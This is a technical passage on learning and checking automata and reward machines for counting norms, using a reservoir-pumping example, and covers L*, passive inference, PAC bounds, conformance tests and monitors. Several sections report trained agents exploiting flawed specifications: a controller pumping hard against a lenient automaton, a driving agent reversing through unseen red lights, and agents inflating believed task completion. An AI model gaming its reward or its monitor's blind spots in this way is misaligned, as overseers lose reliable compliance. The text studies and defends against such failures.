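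Sin'ya shows that finite automata can approximate, as closely as desired, the language of traces that satisfy N3 and end with equally many good and low days. For N3 itself, it is enough to use the lenient automaton with a "safe" state at surplus *c*, which has *c* + 2 states. If all traces are equally likely, a trace has probability 1/(*c* + 1) of reaching surplus *c* before it breaks the norm, so the share of traces that the automaton accepts tends to 1/(*c* + 1) as traces get longer. With 101 states, it wrongly accepts at most about 1% of long traces.

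This figure is less impressive than it looks, because an automaton that rejects every trace does equally well in the long run. Only about 8% of all 90-day traces satisfy N3, and that share tends to zero as the season gets longer.

If the probability of a low day is 0.1, N3 holds forever with probability 8/9, so rejecting every trace would be a serious error. Once the surplus has reached *c*, the probability that it ever falls below zero is 1/9^(*c*+1). With *c* = 9, an automaton with 11 states wrongly accepts fewer than one trace in a billion, provided the controller does not pump harder once the automaton is in its "safe" state.

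## Learning the automaton from traces

Every automaton so far, exact or approximate, started from a written norm. A designer may instead have an official who can judge individual seasons, a file of past seasons marked as compliant or not, or a paragraph of English. Algorithms can produce an automaton from any of these. The limit in a threshold norm is hard to learn, though, because it shows up in traces only when at least one of them crosses it.

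### Asking a teacher

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that learns the smallest DFA for a norm by asking a teacher two kinds of question. *Active Learning of Upward-Closed Sets of Words* (2025) gives the standard definitions:

- A *membership query* presents a trace, and the teacher answers whether it complies.
- An *equivalence query* presents an automaton, and the teacher answers whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a trace on which the automaton and the norm disagree.

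L\* applies the Myhill–Nerode theorem with a finite list of continuations. The learner uses these continuations as tests and keeps a list of histories, which become the states. If extending a listed history by one day produces a history that the tests distinguish from every listed one, the learner adds it to the list. When no such extension remains, the lists define an automaton, and the learner asks an equivalence query.

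The run below applies the version of the algorithm in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* to N1 with *k* = 2. The learner starts with only the empty history and the empty continuation. A single day of either kind complies, so the first automaton has one state and accepts every trace. The teacher returns the counterexample "low, low, low", which violates the norm. The automaton is in the same state after one low day as at the start, but a further "low, low" violates the norm after one low day and complies from the start. The learner therefore adds the history "low" and the test "low, low".

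The second automaton has two states, both accepting, so the same counterexample refutes it. The learner adds the history "low, low" and the test "low". One more low day now breaks the norm outright, so the learner adds that history without further help:

| History | Nothing added | Low added | Low, low added |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | complies | complies | complies |
| low | complies | complies | breaks |
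| low, low | complies | breaks | breaks |
| low, low, low | breaks | breaks | breaks |

The four rows differ, and a day that is not low leaves each row unchanged, so the third automaton has four states and is correct. The run takes three equivalence queries and verdicts on 19 different traces. For a general limit *k*, the learner proposes *k* wrong automata. Each of them accepts every trace, and a single trace of *k* + 1 low days is a counterexample to all of them.

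One breach is therefore enough for the learner to reconstruct the whole automaton, but the teacher has to supply it. Before the first counterexample, the learner has asked only about traces of at most one day. Counterexamples alone are not enough either, because according to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, no polynomial-time method can learn every finite-automaton language from equivalence queries only.

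L\* also has to construct every state of the exact automaton. For *m* states and two kinds of day, the Oxford notes give a bound of about 3*m*² membership queries, plus a smaller number to process counterexamples. For at most 10 low days in any 30, 3*m*² is about 2.7 × 10¹⁵. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains that L\* constructs the equivalence classes of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. N3 has infinitely many of these, so L\* never finishes on it.

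A learner that knows the form of the norm needs far fewer queries. If it knows that the norm limits the total number of low days, it can ask about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 low days and then narrow the range. For *k* = 9, it would then ask about 12, 10 and 9, making eight membership queries in total and no equivalence queries.

### The smallest machine that fits

In passive inference, the learner has a fixed set of labelled traces, cannot query for more, and looks for the smallest machine consistent with them. Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most *n* states exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. A common method encodes the question as a propositional formula and runs a SAT solver, which searches for variable values that make the formula true. The method starts with *n* = 1 and increases *n* until the solver finds such values.

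The smallest machine consistent with the traces may not be the right one. Suppose the file contains four seasons, with zero, one, two and three low days and no other days, and only the last breaks the norm. Any consistent DFA needs at least four states. In a four-state machine, these traces fix three of the eight transitions. The other five are one for a further low day after the breach and four for days that are not low. Each can lead to any of the four states, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 smallest machines, one of which is N1 with *k* = 2. In others, a day that is not low resets the count, or a fourth low day makes the season compliant again.

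*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses a solver to infer reward machines from behaviour, without observing the rewards. The learner's inputs are the environment and the agent's action probabilities after every label sequence up to some length. If the agent acts differently in the same environment state after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states, and the solver takes this as a constraint.

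In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in order on a 16-cell grid. The solver recovered the true machine, apart from the names of its states, from sequences of up to six labels. A theorem guarantees success at length |*S*| × *u*², where *u* is the largest number of machine states allowed. For this grid with *u* = 4, that length is 256. The test produced 168,341 constraints, which the solver took 7 seconds to solve. Adding the assumption that repeating a label never changes the machine's state reduced this to 7,264 constraints and 0.8 seconds, and saved much more time in setting up the problem.

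Shehab and colleagues recommend this assumption only for machines known to satisfy it, and N1 does not. Under the assumption, two low days in a row would count as one.

Their last example shows how an inferred machine can lose a prohibition. A robot had to stack blocks in configuration *a* and then *b* while avoiding configuration *d*. Success brought a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through *d* brought 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases the robot's later actions made no difference to its reward, so it acted at random. The learner therefore had no evidence to distinguish the good outcome from the bad one. More than 1,000 four-state machines fitted this behaviour, and so did a three-state machine, one state smaller than the true one. The same problem arises with a violated state if the agent's actions after a breach no longer affect its reward.

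### How rarely a limit shows itself

Suppose a season lasts 20 days and each day is low with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability of more than 5 low days is 0.01125. The chance that *N* seasons include no such season is (1 − 0.01125)^*N*, which falls to 5% at *N* = 265. For more than 9 low days, the probability is about 7.15 × 10⁻⁶, and *N* rises to about 420,000.

Until the traces include a breach, the smallest automaton consistent with them has one state and accepts everything, whether the true limit is 9, 12 or 20.

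A breach may also not reveal the exact limit. If the file gives only one verdict per season, a season with eight low days shows that the limit is below eight, but not that it is five. Distinguishing a limit of five from a limit of six requires a season with exactly six low days, and the file must cover 337 seasons to include one with 95% confidence. If each day has its own verdict, or a reward machine penalises the breach when it occurs, any breach reveals the limit.

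Changing the controller is far more effective than collecting more of the same data. If full-rate pumping raises the probability of a low day to 0.3 every day, a season has more than 9 low days with probability 0.048, and 61 seasons are enough instead of 420,000. But this means breaking the norm on purpose, which is rarely acceptable outside a simulator.

### How long the episodes have to be

A learner also needs episodes long enough to reveal errors in a wrong machine. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) gives a sufficient length. Its agent uses a hypothesized reward machine for Q-learning with counterfactual updates. When an episode produces rewards that the hypothesis does not predict, the agent stores the episode and infers a new smallest machine that fits all the stored episodes.

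Let |*M*| be the number of environment states, and |*A*₁| and |*A*₂| the sizes of two reward machines. If the machines give different rewards on some label sequence that the environment can produce, they also differ on one of length at most

2^|*M*| × (|*A*₁| + |*A*₂| + 2) − 1.

The proof has three steps:

1. The environment, read as an NFA over labels, becomes a DFA with at most 2^|*M*| states that accepts exactly the label sequences the environment can produce.
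2. Each reward machine becomes a DFA with one extra state that reads labels and rewards together. Its product with the environment's DFA has at most 2^|*M*| × (|*Aᵢ*| + 1) states.
3. Two DFAs that accept different languages already differ on a word shorter than the sum of their sizes.

The hypothesis is always a smallest consistent machine, so it never has more states than the true machine *A*. Episodes of 2^(|*M*|+1) × (|*A*| + 1) − 1 steps are therefore long enough for the agent to find, in the limit, a machine that is correct on everything the environment can produce. For N1 with *k* = 2 and a reservoir model with only ten states, each episode lasts 10,239 days.

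Shehab and colleagues run two machines side by side with the environment and remove loops. The same argument avoids the exponential bound here. The shortest disagreement never repeats a combination of environment state and two machine states, so it has at most |*M*| × |*A*₁| × |*A*₂| steps. In the example, this lowers the bound from 10,239 days to 160.

Xu and colleagues tested their agent on a simulated car, an office grid and a crafting game, using episodes of 100, 1,000 and 400 steps respectively. It reached optimal policies within 100,000, 150,000 and 400,000 training steps. The baselines stayed near zero reward in the first task and reached only 50–60% of the best reward in the others. To save time, the experiments merged states with a polynomial-time method that does not always find the smallest machine, and the convergence theorem does not cover this method. *Reinforcement Learning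 with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) later extended the approach to noisy rewards, and *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to uncertain event labels.

For thresholds, the main obstacle is usually that the traces needed to tell two limits apart are rare, not that they are long. Machines with limits of 9 and 10 give different outputs after ten low days in a row, so a learner needs episodes of at least ten days to distinguish them. But if each day is low with probability 0.1, the probability of ten low days in a row is one in ten billion. The convergence theorem covers such traces only because it lets the number of episodes grow without bound.

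### What "probably approximately correct" promises

An official can judge a single season but cannot certify that an automaton is correct for all seasons, so the usual substitute for an equivalence query is to test the automaton on random traces. This gives a weaker guarantee, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and Angluin (1987) compares with equivalence queries in *Queries and Concept Learning*. A learner is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its automaton gives the wrong verdict on at most a share ε of traces. The share is measured under the distribution that supplied the random traces, and the probability is taken over the random draw of those traces.

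To obtain this guarantee from L\*, the learner tests its *i*-th automaton on (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)/ε traces. An automaton with error above ε passes that test with probability at most δ/2^*i*, and these probabilities add up to at most δ.

For the 20-day season with a limit of 9, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first automaton, which accepts everything, is tested on 369 random traces. The chance that any of them breaks the norm is about 0.3%, so L\* almost always stops there and returns an automaton with no limit. The guarantee still holds, since this automaton is wrong on only 0.0007% of traces.

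Passive inference has a similar guarantee. There are about 1.7 × 10²⁶ ways to build an 11-state DFA over two kinds of day. A given DFA with error above ε agrees with *N* random traces with probability at most (1 − ε)^*N*, so about 6,340 traces are enough to rule out every such DFA with 95% confidence. However, there is a 96% chance that none of these traces contains a breach.

The automaton that accepts everything has an error of about 7 in a million. To exclude it, the designer has to set ε below that error, which raises the passive bound to about 8.9 million traces. The designer can instead sample from a distribution that includes more breaches. In either case the guarantee covers only the sampled distribution, and a controller trained on the learned automaton may produce traces with a different distribution.

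### Learning states and labels together

The methods above assume that someone has already decided what counts as a low day. In Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, a neural network learns the labels and the machine at the same time, from raw observations and rewards. One part of the network converts each observation into probabilities *p*ⱼ for a fixed number of symbols. For each symbol *j*, a matrix *T*ⱼ contains the probability of moving from each machine state to each other one. If *q* is the current list of state probabilities, the next list is

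*q′* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ (*q* *T*ⱼ).

Every operation is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the numbers until the predicted rewards match the observed ones. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes the result more like an ordinary automaton. The agent then uses *q* as an additional input.

The experiments used a small map that the agent observed either as coordinates or as images. In some tasks it had to visit items, sometimes in a given order, and in others it also had to avoid certain items. Over five runs per task, the method generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, which carry a vector of numbers from step to step as memory. Whether the machine was allowed 5 or 30 states made little difference. Dewidar and Umili gave the method the true number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

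The advantage was largest in the tasks with items to avoid, which they attribute to the immediate penalty for each violation. A ban is N1 with *k* = 0, so the first event brings a penalty. With *k* = 9, the first nine events bring none, and the network has to learn to count them before counting improves any prediction. A model with 30 states cannot represent a limit above 28. If each learned transition assigns probability 0.99 to the correct next state, the probability of making no wrong transition over a 90-day season is about 40%.

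#### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

A designer can also train an ordinary recurrent network to classify traces and then extract an automaton from it. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published a method in 2018 that uses L\* with the network as the teacher. Running the network on a trace answers a membership query. For equivalence queries, the method divides the network's possible memory vectors into finitely many regions and compares the resulting automaton with L\*'s current hypothesis. If the two automata classify a trace differently, running the network on it shows whether the trace is a counterexample for L\* or the regions need to be finer.

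When they applied this to a network trained on balanced brackets, successive automata handled increasingly deep nesting. Balanced brackets resemble N3 if opening brackets stand for good days and closing brackets for low days, except that the surplus must also end at zero.

Whether the *network* counts beyond its training lengths depends on its design. In separate experiments in 2018, the same three researchers trained two common types of network, an LSTM and a GRU, on strings of *n* *a*s followed by *n* *b*s. The LSTM, which can keep adding to a number in its memory, counted well beyond the training lengths, but the GRU, whose memory values stay between −1 and 1, did not.

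An extracted automaton can count only up to a bound set by its size. No finite automaton decides N3, so extraction loses the count beyond that bound even if the network counts perfectly. Under N1, an exact extraction may still be of little use. If no training trace exceeded the limit, the training data did not determine what the network does above it, and the automaton reproduces whatever the network does there.

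### Drafting the machine from text

A written norm usually gives its limit as a number, so a language model translating the text does not need to see a breach. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read task descriptions, choose the propositions and write a reward machine for each task. A vision-language model then decides which propositions hold in each image the agent sees. *ARM-FM* (2025) also generates reward machines from descriptions.

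Parac and colleagues compared the drafts with machines written by experts on 12 tasks, with ten runs each. In 114 of the 120 runs, the draft gave the same output as the expert's machine on every trace, and the other six drafts were malformed. When the language model received the experts' propositions, all 120 drafts were correct. In one task, an agent on a grid had to visit six objects in a set order of colours. The agent trained with the expert's reward machine succeeded in 98% of episodes, while agents without a reward machine almost never did. Since training did not use the drafts, these success rates do not measure their quality.

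The tasks involved sequences, loops, orderings and prohibitions, but no numerical limits such as N1. Parac and colleagues write that reward machines "cannot capture properties such as counting". This is true of N3 but not of N1, so a language model could draft a machine for N1. Their tests do not show whether it would get the limit right in a machine with dozens of states.

An agent's experience can correct some drafting errors. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) asked a GPT model for a DFA of the label sequences that might earn a reward. If a rewarded sequence is missing from the DFA, their algorithm adds it to the prompt and asks again, up to a query limit. A separate inference step learns the reward machine. They report 30% faster convergence in two case studies.

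This check can detect a limit that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient. Suppose the agent earns a reward for completing a season with at most 9 low days. A draft with a limit of 7 fails as soon as a season with 8 low days earns the reward. A draft with a limit of 12 accepts every rewarded season, so the algorithm never revises the prompt. For a norm, the lenient error is the dangerous one, and only the inference step could correct it, using seasons that break the norm.

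A designer can check for such errors by asking an official to judge selected traces. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that finitely many verdicts generally do not identify a language. They do identify it if the number of states has a known bound. If both the draft and the true norm have at most 11 states, any difference between them shows up on some trace of at most 21 days. There are about 4.2 million such traces, far too many for an official to judge. If the designer already knows that the norm limits a total and is unsure only of the limit, two traces are enough, one season with nine low days and one with ten.

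## When an inexact automaton can be trusted

Judging a few well-chosen seasons can expose a wrong limit, but a designer often has to use an automaton that may still be wrong on some traces. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often the agent produces those traces once it has learned to satisfy the automaton.

### The disagreement bound

The disagreement set has two parts: the traces that the automaton wrongly accepts and those that it wrongly rejects. For any policy π, let *P*_π be the probability of a set of traces under that policy. Traces on which the automaton and the norm agree contribute equally to both probabilities, so

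*P*_π(norm holds) − *P*_π(automaton accepts) = *P*_π(wrongly rejected) − *P*_π(wrongly accepted).

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and *P*_π(disagreement), so the two probabilities on the left differ by at most *P*_π(disagreement).

Now suppose that *P*_π(disagreement) is at most ε for every policy. Let α be the best policy for the automaton and ν the best policy for the norm. Then

*P*_α(norm holds) ≥ *P*_α(automaton accepts) − ε ≥ *P*_ν(automaton accepts) − ε ≥ *P*_ν(norm holds) − 2ε.

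The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher acceptance probability than α. Planning with the automaton therefore lowers the probability of compliance by at most 2ε. The reduction can be almost that large. For example, with ε = 0.01, one plan might comply with probability 0.900 and have acceptance probability 0.890, while another complies with probability 0.881 and has acceptance probability 0.891. The planner chooses the second, whose probability of compliance is 0.019 lower.

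The same steps show more precisely that the loss is at most *P*_α(wrongly accepted) + *P*_ν(wrongly rejected). The first term is zero for a strict automaton and the second is zero for a lenient one, so the loss is at most ε if the automaton's errors are one-sided.

The condition "for every policy" is hard to meet. The capped counter for N3 meets it with ε = 0 within its horizon. The rounded total of harms does not meet it for any useful ε, because a policy could produce one of the wrongly rejected totals in every episode.

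### A test measures the error under one policy

Suppose a season has 20 days and the norm allows at most 5 low days. Pumping at half rate delivers 6 units of water a day, with a 10% chance of a low day. Pumping at full rate delivers 10 units a day, with a 60% chance of a low day.

The designer has a file of 100 seasons from a cautious controller that always pumped at half rate. Each season has a 1.1% chance of breaking the norm, so the file has a 32% chance of containing no breach. In that case, the learner returns a one-state automaton that accepts everything. This automaton classifies about 99% of new seasons from the same controller correctly.

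The designer then trains a new controller to deliver as much water as possible, with a large penalty if the automaton rejects the season. The automaton never rejects, so the best policy pumps at full rate every day:

| Days at full rate | Water delivered | Seasons with a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 140 | 26% |
| 10 | 160 | 80% |
| 20 | 200 | 99.8% |

The automaton is the same in every row. Training moved the controller towards the traces on which the automaton is wrong, because those traces yield more water and incur no penalty.

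A test error still bounds the error under policies close to the tested one. Full-rate pumping makes a low day six times as likely as half-rate pumping does. If the new controller pumps at full rate on only one fixed day, no trace becomes more than six times as likely, so the error is at most six times the test error of 1.125%, or 6.75%. If it pumps at full rate on all 20 days, the factor can reach 6²⁰, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

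Testing the automaton on a single season of traces from the controller that will be deployed would almost certainly expose the error here. Xu and colleagues build this test into training. Their agent checks its machine against the real rewards in every episode, so it would correct the automaton after the first season with six low days. But this requires a true verdict on every training episode, which an official may be unable to provide.

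Testing during training may also miss errors that appear when someone uses the finished automaton to train another controller, so the second controller needs its own test. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* documents this problem for rewards learned from preferences. Such a reward can seem adequate for the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new policy from scratch. In the experiments, the severity of this failure depended on the design of the reward model and on the trajectories in the dataset.

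### Which errors a use can bear

Strict automata forbid some permitted conduct, and lenient ones let some breaches through. Which error is acceptable depends on what the verdict is for:

| Use | Acceptable error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling an agent that could cause serious harm | wrong rejections | the agent gives up slack, but no accepted trace breaks the limit |
| Fining an operator or closing a plant | wrong acceptances | every rejection is a real breach |
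| Selecting seasons for an official to review | wrong rejections | the official can clear false alarms and sees every breach |
| Proving that a system tolerates all permitted behaviour | wrong acceptances | the proof covers every permitted trace and some others |
| Showing that no policy complies often enough | wrong acceptances | the best acceptance probability is an upper limit on compliance |

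When an automaton's errors are one-sided, a designer can often give a guarantee without estimating ε. The strict automaton for total harm accepts every total up to 950,000 and none above 1,000,000. Suppose some policy stays within 950,000 with probability 0.97. The automaton then accepts that policy's traces with probability at least 0.97, so the policy that maximizes the probability of acceptance also reaches at least 0.97. Because every accepted trace complies with the norm, this maximizing policy stays within 1,000,000 with probability at least 0.97.

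If a lenient automaton accepts some totals above the real limit of 1,000,000, up to 1,050,000, its best policy is guaranteed to stay within 1,050,000 at least as often as any policy stays within 1,000,000. That policy may still exceed the real limit in every episode if the extra 50,000 units of harm bring some reward.

An automaton stricter than the norm protects it only until the automaton reaches its violated state. Suppose the real limit is 10 low days, the automaton enforces a limit of 8, and nine low days have occurred with five days left. The norm still holds, but the automaton has already rejected the season, so the controller has no further penalty to avoid. If it pumps at full rate for the rest of the season, it breaks the real norm with probability 91%, compared with 8% at half rate. A designer can prevent this by penalising every further low day, or by adding a second automaton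 with the real limit.

### Comparing the automaton with an exact counter

The bound requires the highest probability of disagreement under any policy, and finding that probability is a planning problem. A program can add both the automaton and an exact counter to the environment model, mark the final states in which their verdicts differ, and compute the highest probability of ending in one of those states.

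This calculation requires the product that the approximation was meant to avoid. For a limit of a million low days and a random counter with 1,700 states, the model could need 1,700 × 1,000,002 copies of the environment. A designer with enough computing power for that could plan with the exact counter instead. The comparison is still useful on a smaller version of the task, where it shows which behaviour exploits the automaton.

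Checking one fixed policy takes much less work. A simulator runs the trained controller while the automaton and the exact counter both read the trace. If they agree on all 299 simulated seasons, the designer can be 95% confident that this controller causes a disagreement in fewer than 1% of seasons. The guarantee covers only this controller, which is enough because it is the one that will run.

If the automaton is lenient, such a simulation can also show how close the controller is to the best one. Suppose the planner finds that the best acceptance probability is 0.96, and a long simulation with the exact counter shows that the resulting policy complies with probability 0.94. The automaton accepts every compliant trace, so no policy can comply with probability above 0.96, and the controller is within about 0.02 of the best. With a strict automaton, the simulation measures compliance equally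 well, but a better policy may exist among those the automaton rejects.

### Conformance tests

A designer who has the exact automaton can compare it with the inexact one without using the environment. A program searches every pair of states the two can reach on the same trace. If their verdicts never differ, ε is zero for every policy. When the norm is available only through an official's verdicts or a program that judges traces, the designer has to rely on tests.

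Conformance testing compares a known machine, the specification, with a black box whose verdicts the tester can observe but whose states are hidden. Here the learned automaton is the specification and the official is the black box. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) notes that automata learning commonly uses conformance tests in place of equivalence queries.

No finite set of tests can show that a black box matches its specification without an assumption about the black box. If the longest test has 100 days, the black box can agree with the specification for 100 days and differ on day 101 (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*). Testers therefore usually assume a maximum number of states.

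The best-known method under this assumption is the W-method, which T. S. Chow and M. P. Vasilevskii developed independently. Each test has three parts: a history that leads to a chosen state, a few arbitrary days, and a continuation that distinguishes that state from others. If the black box has no more states than the specification, the number of tests is polynomial in the size of the specification, and a black box that passes them all agrees with the specification on all traces.

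Extra states make the method expensive. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), a specification with *s* states and *i* kinds of input needs on the order of *s*² × *i*^(*e*+1) tests if the black box may have *e* extra states. Ignoring constant factors, this formula gives:

| Learned automaton | True norm | Extra states | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 7 low days | at most 9 low days | 2 | 648 |
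| Accepts everything | at most 9 low days | 10 | 2,048 |
| Accepts everything | at most 30 low days | 31 | 4.3 billion |

An official who needs five minutes to judge a season would take about 171 hours to judge 2,048. If a program with an exact counter can judge a million traces a second, it can judge even the 4.3 billion in 72 minutes.

Vaandrager and Melse object that testers rarely have a good reason to assume few extra states, because one additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. A single clause in a norm can have the same effect. For example, if a clause suspends the limit during an officially declared drought, the automaton has to track whether a declaration is in force.

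They propose assuming instead that every state of the black box is within *k* steps of a state that some listed history reaches. They prove that several standard methods, including the W-method, already cover this much larger class of machines. For the automaton that accepts everything, if the only listed history is the empty one and *k* = 10, the 2,048 tests are all the possible traces of 11 days. These tests expose any error in a machine whose states all lie within ten days of the start, and such a machine can have up to 2,047 states.

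This helps most with norms that have many states at a small depth, such as limits on short windows. It helps little with a limit on a total, because the automaton is a long chain and a limit of 30 lies too deep for an official to test exhaustively. Knowing the form of the norm helps far more, since two seasons are then enough to check the limit on a total.

### An exact monitor beside the agent

A monitor reads the trace while the agent acts and stores only the machine's current configuration. A count of ten million fits in three bytes, and each event takes one addition and one comparison. Planning with the same count requires a copy of the environment for each value of the count, or about ten million copies. If the environment has 10,000 states, the planner must store 10¹¹ values, which take up 800 GB at 8 bytes each.

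A monitor processes only one configuration at a time, so an exact monitor is often practical for a norm that is too large to plan with. It can supply verdicts for simulations, detect breaches by an agent trained on an approximate automaton, and trigger a switch to a safer policy.

However, detecting a breach does not prevent it. In the 20-day season with a limit of 5, the monitor could make the controller pump at half rate once the count reaches 5. If half-rate pumping carried no risk, this rule would always keep the norm. If it carries a 10% daily risk and the switch happens with ten days left, the season still ends in a breach with probability 65%. Switching at a count of 3 with ten days left would lower this to 7%.

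The monitor supplies the count, but choosing when to switch requires an estimate of what could happen afterwards. A short binomial calculation is enough in this example. If pumping today affects the risk next week, choosing when to switch is a planning problem.

Monitors can also provide rewards during training. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) build monitors from a version of LTLf in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1. The monitors use registers to store quantities such as the lowest or highest value of a subformula so far, and give a reward at every step. In the paper's experiments, these monitors did at least as well as true-or-false monitors, and better in some environments.

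The agent still learns in a product of the environment and the monitor. Adalat and Belardinelli define the states of this product to include the monitor's control state but not its register values, although the rewards depend on both. A policy that depends only on these states can be suboptimal, for the same reason that a reservoir controller needs to know the count. If the agent also observes the registers, it has to learn what to do at their different values, as it would with counters.

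### Wrong labels

An exact automaton gives the right verdict for the labels it reads, but those labels may be wrong. Suppose the gauge mistakenly reports "low" on 1% of days that are not low. Over 1,000 such days, it adds about 10 false low days to the count.

If the limit is 20 and there are 15 real low days in 1,000 days, the automaton falsely reports a breach with probability 93%. Raising the alarm threshold to 30 reduces this to about 4%, but a period with 25 real low days, which does break the norm, then goes undetected about 8% of the time. Missed low days cause the opposite error, and the two errors cancel only by chance.

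How far errors accumulate depends on the norm:

- **Totals (N1)** keep every false alarm until the end.
- **Windows (N2)** drop a false alarm when it leaves the window. A 30-day window contains about 0.3 of them on average.
- **Comparisons (N3)** suffer twice from each false alarm, because the surplus falls by 1 when it should have risen by 1. Over 1,000 days this lowers the surplus by about 20.
- **Runs** reset after a day that is not low, so isolated false alarms do little harm. One missed low day, however, can split a long run into two permitted ones.

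These figures assume that errors on different days are independent. Suppose instead that the gauge is faulty for the whole period with probability 1% and otherwise works perfectly. The average number of false alarms is still about 10, but any given period has either none or nearly a thousand, so moving the threshold by 10 no longer helps.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, show how agents can exploit such errors. Their agents do not observe the true labels when they act and have to estimate the state of a reward machine. The researchers compared three ways of doing this:

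- *Naive* takes the predicted labels as true and runs the machine on them, so one mistake can affect every later state.
- *Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each machine state and treats the label errors at different steps as independent.
- *Temporal dependency modelling* trains a model to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history.

In one environment, a robot has to find gold and take it to a depot. If it believes a square contains gold with probability 0.3, digging there twice does not change that probability. But updating as if each dig were independent raises the belief to 0.51 after two digs and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after *k*. The trained agent dug repeatedly in the same place and then went to the depot.

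In a driving task, the agent had to fetch a package without running a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so the agent could not see the light when it reversed through the intersection. Because the light was red less than half the time, the naive method predicted that no violation had occurred. The trained agent often reversed through red lights.

In this failure, the driving agent had found a manoeuvre whose label nobody could infer from its observations. Distribution shift does not explain the failure, because Li and colleagues kept training the label predictor on the agent's own data. With independent updating, the agent took this uncertainty into account and avoided the manoeuvre. But the method failed in a kitchen-cleaning task, where the agent wandered outside until it believed that the chores were done. Only temporal dependency modelling did well in all the environments. It needs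 training data that includes the true machine states, and such data may be hard to collect for a state that occurs only near a rare breach.

Noisy labels also make it harder to learn the machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, 2026) presents a method that searches for the machine that best covers the histories with the least uncertain labels. Agents using the learned machines performed about as well as agents using handcrafted ones. Handcrafted machines can also miscount when their labels are wrong, so matching their performance does not show that the method removes accumulated errors.

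### Norms without a last day

Even with an exact automaton and correct labels, a planner can go wrong because its transition probabilities are slightly inaccurate. If a norm has a horizon of *H* steps and the modelled probability of each possible set of next states is off by at most δ, any policy's chance of compliance changes by at most *H*δ. Without a horizon, *H* has no limit, so this bound no longer applies.

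Suppose the water must never fall below an emergency mark, and the controller can use pump 1 or switch permanently to pump 2. One pump never causes a breach, and the other causes one with probability 0.0001 each day. The worse pump keeps the norm with probability 99.1% over 90 days and 69% over ten years. If the norm has no end, that pump eventually causes a breach with probability 1. A model that swaps the two pumps' breach probabilities has errors of only 0.0001, but the policy that is optimal in that model keeps the endless norm with probability 0 instead of 1.

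In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call an objective robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is always close to optimal in the real environment. They adapt an earlier example to show that safety norms without a horizon are not robust. In one fixed environment, arbitrarily small errors in the model can lead to a policy that never keeps the norm, even though another policy always does.

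They also prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee, for all safety norms, a limit on the number of poor policies it produces that is independent of the transition probabilities. The proof uses two environments like the two assignments of the pumps. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to produce at most 1,000 poor policies. If the daily risk is 0.00005, the first 2,001 samples will most likely contain no breach in either environment, so they give the algorithm no way to distinguish the two. No policy is close to optimal in both, so the algorithm must exceed its limit in at least one.

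Discounted rewards are robust because distant events hardly count. With γ = 0.99, a penalty after 1,000 days has a weight of about 0.00004. For the same reason, discounting gives a controller little incentive to prevent a late breach. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine can preserve the best policies of a safety norm for all possible transition probabilities.

Average rewards can represent a safety norm exactly. A machine outputs a reward of 1 at every step until a breach and 0 afterwards. The long-run average is then 1 if the norm holds forever and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of compliance. It therefore changes as abruptly as that probability when the transition probabilities change, so average rewards are not robust either.

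Alur and colleagues left open whether average-reward machines could represent every LTL norm. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that they can, provided that the machine observes the environment's states and actions as well as the labels. In one example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Rewards without memory cannot express this norm, because a car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits. A reward machine can express it by tracking whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one.

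The same work proves that an agent can learn an optimal policy for any LTL norm in the limit by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. Earlier methods needed a parameter whose correct value depended on the unknown transition probabilities. The new method removes this requirement, but it does not make the objective robust, and it gives no bound on how long learning takes. After any finite amount of training, the policy may still be far from optimal.
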